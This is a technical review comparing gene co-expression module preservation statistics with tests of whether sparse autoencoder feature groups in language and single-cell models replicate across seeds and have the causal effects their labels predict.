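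They measure density and connectivity. Density is how strongly the module's members are linked in the test data, for example the mean of aᵢⱼ over all pairs in the module. Connectivity is whether the pattern of strong and weak links is the same in the reference and test data, for example the correlation between the two sets of rᵢⱼ values, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation of genes i and j.

The two can disagree. Suppose three genes have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in the reference data.

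| Correlations in the test data | Mean (0.67 in the reference) | Match with the reference pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.67 | −0.85 |

In the first row, the module has become much looser but kept its structure. In the second, it is as tight as before, but different genes are at its centre.

To find out what chance would give, Langfelder and colleagues shuffle the module labels among the genes of the test network many times and recompute each statistic. This gives

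Z = (observed value − mean of shuffled values) / standard deviation of shuffled values.

They take the median Z of four density statistics and the median Z of three connectivity statistics, and average the two medians:

Zsummary = (Zdensity + Zconnectivity) / 2.

A Zsummary above 10 is strong evidence that the module is preserved, a value between 2 and 10 is weak to moderate evidence, and a value below 2 is no evidence. The researchers based these cut-offs on their own simulations and call them rough guidelines. In one simulation, they preserved five of ten modules. All five scored above 10, but only three of the other five scored below 2.

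Later users have tended to treat the cut-offs as firmer than this. *Representation Methods of Transcriptomics with Applications in Neuroimmune Biology* presents them as the standard convention and classes a module at or below 2 as "not preserved". But a module can score below 2 just because it is small, so a low score doesn't show that the module isn't preserved.

Larger modules get a higher Z at the same density because the mean over more pairs varies less under shuffling. Suppose the links in a network have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a module's mean link is 0.05 above the average. A module of 10 genes has 45 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the shuffled means would have a standard deviation of 0.1/√45, or about 0.015, and Z would be about 3. A module of 100 genes with the same density has 4,950 pairs, and its Z would be about 35. Pairs that share a gene are not independent, so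 the real difference is smaller, but Langfelder and colleagues found that Zsummary depends strongly on size.

For comparing modules of different sizes, they propose the median rank instead. They rank the modules on each observed statistic, take each module's median rank for density and for connectivity, and average the two. This doesn't require shuffling, so it is quick and much less dependent on module size. But it is only a relative measure, so some module will come first even if none of them is preserved.

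Both measures also work for groups that didn't come from an algorithm. Langfelder and colleagues took 24 genes listed in GO under cholesterol synthesis and used the livers of female mice as the reference. The pattern of links between these genes looked very similar in male livers, was weaker in fat, and was missing in brain and muscle. A group can therefore fail to replicate because the new samples really are different. The liver makes cholesterol, so the pattern's absence in brain and muscle is no reason to doubt the group in liver.

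The same problem of thresholds led to later work on the shuffling. Langfelder and colleagues reported Z partly because accurate p-values would have needed far too many shuffles. Ritchie, Watts and colleagues (2016) object to using heuristics to judge significance, and offer a permutation method for large data sets in *A Scalable Permutation Approach Reveals Replication and Preservation Patterns of Network Modules*.

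### How well gene networks replicate

Small experiments give unreliable networks. In *Guidance for RNA-seq co-expression network construction and analysis*, Ballouz, Verleyen and Gillis (2015) used guilt by association to score networks from 1,970 RNA sequencing samples. A network needed more than 20 samples, with over 10 million reads each, to perform as well as one from microarrays. The pooled network had an AUROC of about 0.71. Performance depended on the number of experiments in almost the same way as for microarrays, which suggests that a gold-standard network would need thousands of samples.

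Pooling experiments helps because chance correlations differ from one experiment to the next. With 20 samples, two unrelated genes typically have a correlation of about 0.22 by chance. Averaging over 50 such experiments shrinks this to about 0.03 but leaves real correlations unchanged. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the experiments share. Ballouz and colleagues found that the hubs of the RNA sequencing network overlapped little with those of the microarray network, and they attribute this to noise that correlates differently in each technology. Adding more microarray experiments would therefore probably have produced the same hubs.

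Networks built from single-cell data are even noisier. In *Exploiting single-cell expression to characterize co-expression replicability*, Crow, Paul and colleagues (2016) built networks from many single-cell and bulk data sets and pooled them one at a time in random order. The single-cell networks performed well below the bulk ones at first, and both improved as more were added. In a comparison of networks from separate batches of cells, the mean AUROC was only 0.54, but pooling raised it too. The networks evidently share some functional signal that is too weak to be of much use in any one of them. A module from a single small data set deserves little trust until it has been checked against another data set.

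### Features that do not come back

Repeating a co-expression analysis can change the modules but not the genes, whereas retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may change the features themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

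To compare the SAEs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They did this separately for the decoder directions and for the encoder directions, which determine what each feature responds to. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

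Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These features were harder to label on average, but some were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A label can therefore be correct even when its feature appears in only one SAE, but it may not describe a standard part of the model.

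Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training far more often. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the share of the other SAEs that had a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The results depended on the type of SAE:

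| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The SAEs with the most stable features reconstruct the activations least well. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, which look worse, because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to agree and used half as many features on a different model.

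Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels for those features could still get high detection scores. Repeating the analysis can therefore reveal a difference between trained and random networks that doesn't show up in label scores.

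The results also depend on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds falls as SAEs get larger. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, an earlier study by Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that features change with dictionary size and that researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. No size obviously gives a complete list of features, so researchers should at least check whether a group found at one size also appears at another.

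The amount of training text has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A TopK-style SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features were shared with the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% were shared. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features would recur.

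Groups may sometimes be more reproducible than their members. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The plane was also recoverable, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because 20 directions can cover a plane in many ways. In GPT-2, the unstable features, taken together, also spanned similar subspaces from seed to seed. But the effective dimension of these subspaces was about 60% that of the whole space, so this result is only weak evidence about whether any particular group of a few dozen features would reappear.

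### Matching features between dictionaries

Langfelder and colleagues could use a list of human genes to study chimpanzees because biologists already knew which genes corresponded. With features, researchers first have to work out which ones correspond, and errors in this matching can make the groups look less stable or more stable than they are.

The Hungarian algorithm always returns a partner for a feature, even when the match is poor. Ghosh and colleagues describe a feature for medical words whose partner responded to mathematical expressions and code, with a moderate similarity between the two directions of 0.4 to 0.6. A minimum similarity is needed before carrying over a label or group membership.

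Shared starting weights are easier to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs does not show that independently trained SAEs would agree. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may also have shared starting weights. In two of their three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

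Even two features with the same direction can be active on different text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines the two into one measure of how differently a matched pair contributes to a layer:

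error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the activations, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, the error is 0.20 if ρ is also 0.95, but 0.86 if ρ is 0.6. Li tested matched pairs in image models by removing each feature separately and comparing the changes in the output. The changes were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, and for none when Li shuffled the matches. A rule that predicted nearly the same changes whenever the error was at most 0.25 was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but it also did well on a second sample of features.

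One-to-one matching cannot handle splitting at all. Suppose a feature in one SAE corresponds to four in another, each active on a different quarter of its activity. The activation similarity with each part is √(1/4), or 0.5, so all four fail a cut-off of 0.7. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport instead. They give each feature a mass equal to its share of the total squared activation, then find the cheapest way to move all the mass from one SAE to the other, where moving it between similar features costs less. (They add a small penalty that spreads the mass out a little.) In the ideal case, a quarter of the feature's mass goes to each of the four parts. For groups I and J, the share of I's mass that goes to J is

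θ = P(I, J) / a(I),

where P(I, J) is the mass moved from I to J and a(I) is the total mass of I. This makes it possible to match whole groups without finding a single partner for every member.

### A preservation test for feature groups

A version of the test by Langfelder and colleagues for groups based on co-activation could run as follows:

1. Train two SAEs, A and B, on the same layer with different random seeds. Compute phi between the features of A on one collection of text and cluster them into groups.
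2. Match the features of A to those of B by decoder direction, and discard pairs with a cosine below 0.7. Record each group's coverage, the share of its members that still have a partner.
3. Give every partner in B the group membership of its match in A.
4. Run new documents through the model and compute phi between the members of each group in B. The mean is the group's density. The correlation between these values and the original ones in A, pair by pair, is its connectivity.
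5. Make 1,000 random groups by replacing each member with another matched feature of B that fires about as often. Compute density and connectivity for these too, and convert the real values to Z.

Suppose 30 of a group's 50 features have partners. Their mean phi on the new documents is 0.12, while the random groups average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Zdensity is then 10, which is good evidence that those 30 features belong together in both SAEs. The other 20 either exist only in A or appear in the other SAE in a different form. Reporting only Zdensity would hide these unmatched features. Zdensity also depends on group size, so a report should include the mean phi as well.

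Matching by decoder direction matters here because partners chosen for firing at the same times as the original features would have to co-activate much as the originals did, leaving little for step 4 to test. For groups based on decoder angle, matching by direction would cause the same problem, so activations are the better basis for matching.

The random groups must be drawn from matched features of similar frequency, because frequency affects both phi and a feature's chance of having a partner. In the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Random groups drawn from the whole SAE would therefore contain too many rare features.

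If a group fails, the researcher should repeat steps 4 and 5 on the original features of A with the new documents. If the features still group together in A but not in B, the group depends on how the SAE was trained. If they no longer group together in A either, the group probably depended on the original text. Resampling whole documents, as Suvorikova and colleagues do for their transport shares, would show how much the result depends on a few documents.

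The test will not work for most supernodes. If 42% of features have partners, a supernode of five has on average about two features with partners, which leaves a single pair and no pattern to compare. A group of 50 would have only about 21. When few features have partners, it would be better to cluster B separately and calculate what share of the group's mass goes to the best-matching group in B. A large group receives more mass by chance, so a 30% share is no better than chance if the target holds 30% of B's mass. The researcher should also choose the target using separate documents, because the confidence intervals of Suvorikova and colleagues assume that the groups were fixed in advance.

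### Groups that are stable for the wrong reason

A group can pass this test even if its members have nothing in common but a topic. Two features that fire mostly in code can have a high phi in mixed text for that reason alone. If both have partners in B that behave the same way, the partners' phi will be about as high. New documents won't reveal this if they contain the same mixture of topics. The random groups will mostly combine features from different topics, so the real group will get a high Z.

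Repeating step 4 on code alone tests the suspected cause by changing it. Another seed or a larger SAE cannot replace this test, because neither changes the text.

Gene modules have the same weakness. Langfelder and colleagues note that modules from a single tissue may simply distinguish its cell types. Such a module should replicate well in new patients because their samples also vary in cell proportions, and its Zsummary could easily exceed 10.

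Pooling has the same limit. Crow and colleagues combined 163 single-cell networks and found that the expression level of the genes in a GO category predicted how well the network performed on it. A pool of 163 bulk networks showed no such relationship. Adding more single-cell data would have strengthened the pattern, and it took a comparison with another kind of measurement to show that the pattern was not a general property of gene function.

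## Does intervening on a group have the effect its label predicts?

A group of features may not have the effect its label suggests, even if the group reappears in new documents and in a retrained SAE, and the label accurately predicts when the members fire. To find out, a researcher has to change the group's activity and see what happens to the output.

Biologists have tested whether cells need a gene more when they express it more. Yeast makes much more RNA from certain genes when it grows without oxygen. In *Correlation between transcript profiles and fitness of deletion mutants*, Tai, Snoek and colleagues (2007) deleted 27 of these genes, one per strain, and grew the strains in competition without oxygen. Only five of the deletions put the yeast at a clear disadvantage. In bacteria, *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports 14 comparisons between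 growth conditions. The change in a gene's expression was almost unrelated to the change in how much the cells needed it, with correlations no stronger than 0.15.

Cells can also need a gene without turning it up. The fungus *Candida albicans* sometimes grows as long filaments, and *Filamentation Involves Two Overlapping, but Distinct, Programs of Filamentation* describes mutants that fail to form them. In nearly every condition tested, most of the mutants that failed were missing a gene that the normal fungus doesn't turn up when it forms filaments.

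Deleting a gene that has a function can still have no effect, because another gene may compensate for the loss. The same is true of features, which is one reason to intervene on whole groups.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Suppose a feature group has the label "Texas", and a language model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The label suggests three predictions:

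- Necessity: if a researcher sets the group to zero, the model stops answering "Austin".
- Sufficiency: if a researcher amplifies the group while the model reads a question about Los Angeles, the model answers "Austin" instead of "Sacramento".
- Specificity: neither change has much effect on answers that have nothing to do with Texas.

A group can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Features that help with grammar in every sentence may be necessary for "Austin" but are not specific to it. If two groups carry the same information, neither is necessary, though either may be sufficient.

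Researchers often measure specificity by a ratio:

specificity = |change in what the label names| / |change in everything else|.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses such a ratio in a toy network whose true features the researchers already knew. One SAE recovered those features with a precision of 1.00, but the paper treats even this as correlational evidence until someone intervenes. It also describes an intervention that failed because a learned direction pointed opposite to the true feature. The code steered the network the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero. When an ablation or steering experiment finds no effect, the experiment itself may therefore be at fault.

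A ratio alone doesn't set a minimum effect size. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a particle physics network, uses a stricter standard. It counts a feature as causal only if its effect is large enough, specific to the concept, and larger than that of control features that fire about as often.

### Modules in two models of the cell

Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer and scGPT applies the biologists' whole procedure to features. Combining PMI and Leiden gave 141 modules in Geneformer and 76 across the 12 layers of scGPT. Kendiukhov labelled each feature by running enrichment tests on the 20 genes on which it was most active. The modules have broad themes, which for the six in Geneformer's first layer are the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, translation, protein quality control, and the cell's skeleton and adhesion.

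Nearly half of Geneformer's features had no label, and Kendiukhov found that between 95% and 98.5% of these shared a module with labelled features in the four layers examined. This is weak support for guilt by association, because such coarse groups make the result almost unavoidable. In layer 11, eight modules hold 99.3% of all features, with about 570 in each, and more than half of the layer's features have labels. Almost any feature that belongs to a module will therefore share it with a labelled one. The figure for unlabelled features in that layer is 98.5%, slightly below the 99.3% for all features. Kendiukhov acknowledges this problem and adds that features may co-activate because of shared statistical properties rather than shared biology.

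The atlas also includes an intervention. Kendiukhov set 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer to zero, one at a time, and let the remaining layers run. The specificity ratio compared the change in the model's output scores at genes that match the feature's label with the change at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. Three of the ten most specific features show what the ratio can hide:

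| Feature's label | Change at matching genes | Change at other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regulation of cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| Mitotic spindle (feature 4516) | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 |
| Mitotic spindle (feature 1023) | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

The first feature has the highest ratio of all 50 because it hardly affects other genes, but feature 1023 changed the scores of its own genes 13 times as much. Removing one of the two mitotic spindle features raised the scores of the matching genes, while removing the other lowered them. The ratio doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so both count as specific. If a group contained both features, removing the whole group might have less effect than removing feature 1023 alone.

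The 2.36 is also hard to read as support for the labels. Setting a feature to zero directly changes the network only where the feature was active, and the label came from the genes on which it was most active. We should therefore expect the effect to be somewhat concentrated on those genes even if the label describes them badly. A harder test would compare each feature with another that is active on many of the same genes but has a different label.

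In scGPT, the median ratio was only 0.98, and none of the 50 features tested had a ratio above 2. The inputs probably caused this. scGPT takes each gene's expression level as input, but Kendiukhov had not kept the original levels and set every gene to 1.0 instead. No real cell expresses every gene equally, so the features may not have behaved as they normally do. The result is not good evidence that scGPT's features are less specific than Geneformer's. Both experiments also removed single features, so neither tested a module's label.

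Kendiukhov chose features with many annotations for these tests. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) later removed that restriction, ablating all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5 and counting how many features in three later layers changed. Eight of the 20 most influential features (40%) had no label, compared with 46% of all the features traced, so labels were about as common among the most influential features as they were overall. Testing only labelled features would therefore miss many of those with the widest effects.

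### Turning down real genes

Networks such as Geneformer also allow a test in which biologists intervene in the cell. For the atlas, Kendiukhov used data from K562 cells in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time. The genes included 48 regulators, which control the activity of other genes. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells for each gene through Geneformer and looked for features that were more or less active than in untreated cells.

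Of the 100 genes tested, 92 changed at least one feature when turned down. But only three of the 48 regulators changed features that represented more of the regulator's known target genes than expected. Geneformer's features evidently respond to a change in the cell but seldom reflect which regulator caused it.

Kendiukhov then retrained the SAE on a mixture of K562 cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best of four layers, the number rose to five of 48, but none of the original three regulators was among them. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not the SAE, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Random sets of three and five regulators drawn from the 48 would have none in common 71% of the time, so both results may be mostly chance. The average gene also changed only about 2.5 features, and the database of known targets is incomplete, which would make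 real regulation hard to detect.

The result agrees with Kendiukhov's finding that adding attention links to simple properties of single genes did not improve predictions of knockdown effects. In another study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) used the same kind of data to test causal links between features, ablating 120 labelled features and recording which features changed in later layers. Most of the changed features also co-activated with features in the earlier layer, and Kendiukhov takes this as validation of both methods. The last column gives the overlap expected by chance, calculated from the feature counts in the atlas.

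| Layers | Changed features that also co-activate | All features that co-activate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

Co-active features make up almost the whole layer, so a random selection would overlap with them just as much. The two analyses also started from entirely different features in the earlier layer. A more informative test would rank the later features by how strongly they co-activate with one earlier feature, then check whether the highest-ranked ones change most when that earlier feature is set to zero.

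Kendiukhov also turned the causal links into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of them with the knockdown data. The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.038. For 6.0% of the source genes, the predicted targets included significantly more genes that responded than expected, but about 5% would pass that cut-off by chance. A valid ablation experiment on the model can therefore reveal very little about the cell.

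### Removing or amplifying several features

The effect of a group can differ from the sum of its members' effects. Suppose an output depends on features A and B, and removing both takes away 1 unit of it. Removing them separately can have quite different results:

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint effect / sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
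| Their contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

In the last row, a researcher who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*, Kendiukhov measured the ratio for groups of Geneformer features with related labels and found 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov interprets values below 1 as redundancy and as evidence that Geneformer has no steps that require several features at once. But in the table, the ratio is below 1 when a step requires both features and above 1 when the features can replace one another.

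The way of measuring effects may explain the numbers better. Elsewhere in the paper, Kendiukhov expresses an ablation's effect as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose the ratios use this measure too, with the standard deviation of the changes themselves. If n features have equal and independent effects, removing all of them multiplies the average change by n and the standard deviation by √n. The ratio is then

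√n / n = 1/√n,

which is 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets, very close to the reported values. The one triplet that combined two different pathways had a ratio of 0.56, so there is no sign that features with related labels overlap more than others.

In the same paper, Kendiukhov tested sufficiency by amplifying 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. If these features were labelled "maturity", one might expect amplifying them to make the model treat an immature cell as more mature. Multiplying each one's activation by five in immature cells moved the output away from maturity on average for nine of the 14, but the three features in the last layer moved it towards maturity in every cell. All the shifts were tiny, at most 0.003 in cosine similarity, so single features may be too weak for a good test. Still, knowing which cells these features are more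 active in would not have been enough to predict even the direction of their effect.

Labels for language-model features can fail in a similar way. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that fires most strongly on statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers if the label describes its effect. Instead, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher at a moderate strength, and the disclaimers vanished at twice that strength. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but amplifying a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B changed the style without damaging the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched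 50 Qwen features and found no other clean switch in style. They attributed this to the text already deteriorating at the strengths that changed its style.

They also suppressed three Qwen features with labels for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. When they suppressed all three together, the model wrote recipes and instructions for changing a tyre in sentences with placeholders where the ingredients or tools should have been. Suppressing any one of the features at the same strength left the recipes and instructions intact. Neither the three labels nor any obvious label for the group would predict an effect on recipes.

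Suppressing three features pushes the activations almost twice as far as suppressing one, so the damage might have come from the size of the push. To check this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried 50 random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in six of 2,400 answers with the random directions, compared with seven of 72 when the three features were suppressed. Size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, which the usual checks for loops and very short answers can miss.

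### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

If activity is a poor guide to effect, a researcher can group units by estimates of their effects from the start. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, did this for single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, they gave every neuron two profiles. If m is the neuron's activation, xₜ is the representation of input token t, and yⱼ is the model's score for a possible next token j, the entries are

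input profile: xₜ · ∂m/∂xₜ

output profile: m · ∂yⱼ/∂m.

The input profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate answer. For two neurons, let a be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and b that of their output profiles, with negative values replaced by zero. Their similarity is the harmonic mean

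2ab / (a + b),

averaged over the prompts in which both neurons matter. If two neurons respond to "Dallas" in nearly the same way, with a = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, b is 0 and so is their similarity. An ordinary average would give 0.45. Grouping by co-activation would probably put these two neurons together as well, since they respond to the same word.

Arora and colleagues then applied spectral clustering. The resulting groups almost never contained two neurons with entirely opposite effects, while k-means on the combined profiles mixed such neurons in 10% to 14% of pairs. But the groups were not well separated. Arora and colleagues measured this by the silhouette score,

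(distance to the nearest other group − distance to own group) / the larger of the two,

which runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A score of 0.19 means that a neuron's distance to its own group is about 81% of its distance to the next one. A slightly different similarity measure could move many neurons to another group, so the borders deserve little weight.

Arora and colleagues tested the labelling step separately on eight groups that people had chosen by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model each described what drives each group (its inputs) and what it promotes (its outputs), and another model used the descriptions to predict the profiles. For inputs, predictions from the expert's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true values, and those from the model's had 0.77. For outputs, the averages were 0.65 for the expert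 and 0.81 for the model. The comparison is biased towards the model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts, as measured by the same score.

Finally, they divided the neurons for all the state-capital questions into 64 groups, labelled each group automatically, and set the neurons in one group at a time to zero. The table gives the most likely next tokens for three questions.

| Group set to zero | Correct answer Austin | Correct answer Sacramento | Correct answer Atlanta |
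|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
| The group for the city and state in question | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% | Sacramento 89.1% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% | not reported | Georgia 72.3%, Atlanta 26.6% |

The first label predicts the effect very well. When its group is set to zero, the model names the state instead of its capital in all three cases, although it already preferred "Georgia" in the third before the intervention. The results in the second row are less consistent. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, but removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. Removing most other groups had little effect on the Austin question, so it is less likely that removing just any group would have done the same.

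Arora and colleagues call the labels accurate and cite the third group as an example. It seems to suppress southern capitals, and the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5% to 98.4% when the group was ablated. A label that describes an effect should predict its direction on more than one question, but the same ablation didn't help with Atlanta, another southern capital. "Atlanta" had a probability of 26.6%, compared with about 34% after the removal of several groups with irrelevant labels, such as "Jacksonville Florida".

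These ablations are also not fully independent of the labels. Arora and colleagues chose and described the groups by their estimated effects on the answer, so setting a group to zero mainly tests whether those estimates are accurate for a large change. The test is still useful because gradients describe only small changes.

In another experiment, they looked for groups that influenced whether a model gave harmful advice. Removing one group stopped the harmful answers, but they concluded that the group seemed to be responsible for general instruction-following. A group like this can be necessary for a behaviour without being very specific to it.

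### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a much larger test of sufficiency. They started from an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B for a question such as the one about Dallas. A language model wrote a few short probe sentences about the question's concepts, and fixed rules gave each feature a role and a name based on where it was most active in those sentences. For example, one feature was named "Say (capital)" because in the probes it also fired on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". In the original question it was most active on "is", which made it look like a detector for that word. Features with the same role and name were grouped into a supernode.

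To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo took two questions, suppressed the supernodes belonging to the first answer, and amplified those belonging to the second. They counted a swap as successful if the second answer appeared in the model's continuation. The 50 states give 2,450 ordered pairs. They also tried the method on book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

They compared the labelled groups with two kinds of control. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups but came from outside all the relevant groups. To build the influence-matched sets, they added features in order of influence on the output, starting with the most influential, until the set's total influence equalled that of the labelled groups.

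| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups have a large lead in the first three domains. (For founders, another table in the paper gives their success rate as 50.0%.) The result for painters is inconclusive. The influence-matched test covered only 56 of the painter pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those 56, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

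The 72.8% success rate depends on choosing the best result for each pair. A question about Dallas involves groups for the city, the state and the capital, which can be amplified in seven combinations. Amplifying all three at a fixed strength succeeded for 31.4% of the pairs, and amplifying only the state and capital, the best single combination, succeeded for 43.6%. Choosing the best of the seven combinations for each pair raised the rate to 69.8%, and trying other strengths on the failures raised it to 72.8%. A researcher who had to choose one combination in advance should therefore expect a rate closer to 44%.

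Birardi and Paulo gave the random features a similar advantage by taking the best of three sets and using the same search for strengths. The paper's figures for these sets aren't quite consistent, since another table puts the success rate of a single random set at 4.6%, higher than the 0.7% for the best of three. The labelled groups still outperform the random sets by a wide margin, because even seven independent attempts with a 4.6% chance each would succeed at least once only 28% of the time.

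### Suppressing an answer is easy

The random sets were much better at removing the old answer than at producing a new one. For state capitals, they suppressed the original answer in 83% of cases, while the labelled groups did so in 93%. In the other three domains, random features suppressed it more often than the labelled groups:

| Domain | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% |
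| Authors | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Founders | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% |

These figures come from amplifying and suppressing all three groups at the fixed strength. Producing a particular new answer is much stronger evidence for a label than removing the original one. Many kinds of damage can stop a model from outputting "Austin", but very few changes will make it output "Sacramento". If a researcher reports only that changing a group removed an answer, changing a random set of the same size might have had the same effect.

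Success also depends on which part of the question a group represents. Used alone, groups for what the model reads, such as the city, succeeded in 4.8% of swaps on average across the four domains. Groups for the intermediate step, such as the state, succeeded in 28.5%, and groups for the answer in 24.7%. Adding the groups for what the model reads to the others usually made results worse. In the domain about authors, amplifying the groups for the book and the author worked for 66.7% of pairs, but adding the group for the character reduced this to 5.6%. The label "Katniss Everdeen" may accurately describe when a group fires even if amplifying that group doesn't help make the model name her author.

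### Influence as a node degree baseline

The influence-matched control serves much the same purpose as the node degree baseline for gene networks, since it ranks features by how much they contribute to the output, without using labels. If labelled groups worked only because they contained features that contribute a lot, the top-ranked features should work about as well.

They worked far worse, succeeding in only 4.2% of state swaps. One likely reason is that many questions share the features that carry much of a graph's influence. In the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, features with the same role in both carried about half of the total influence. Such features resemble multifunctional genes. They help with any question about a state capital, so amplifying them does little to favour Austin over Sacramento.

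Neither control matches the labelled groups in both number of features and influence. The random sets match only in number, and the influence-matched sets contain far fewer features. Swaps that started from each of the other 49 states and all had Austin as the new answer allow a closer comparison. Swaps using the labelled groups amplified 96.5 features on average and succeeded from 40 states. Swaps using the 100 most influential features succeeded from only six, even though those features had more than twice as much total influence.

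That control had one attempt at each strength, while the labelled groups could try seven combinations. In an earlier version of this control, Birardi and Paulo let the influential features keep the labels of the automatic groups and used those labels to select combinations, even though the control was supposed to lack that information. The top 200 features succeeded from 82% of the states with the labels and from 2% without them.

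More attempts alone would probably not have made it work. Birardi and Paulo took 22 features that a person had chosen and labelled for the Dallas question, shuffled the labels among them, and tried the same seven combinations, without success from any state. With the correct labels, amplifying only four of these features at a time succeeded from 38 of the 49 states, almost as well as the much larger automatic groups did.

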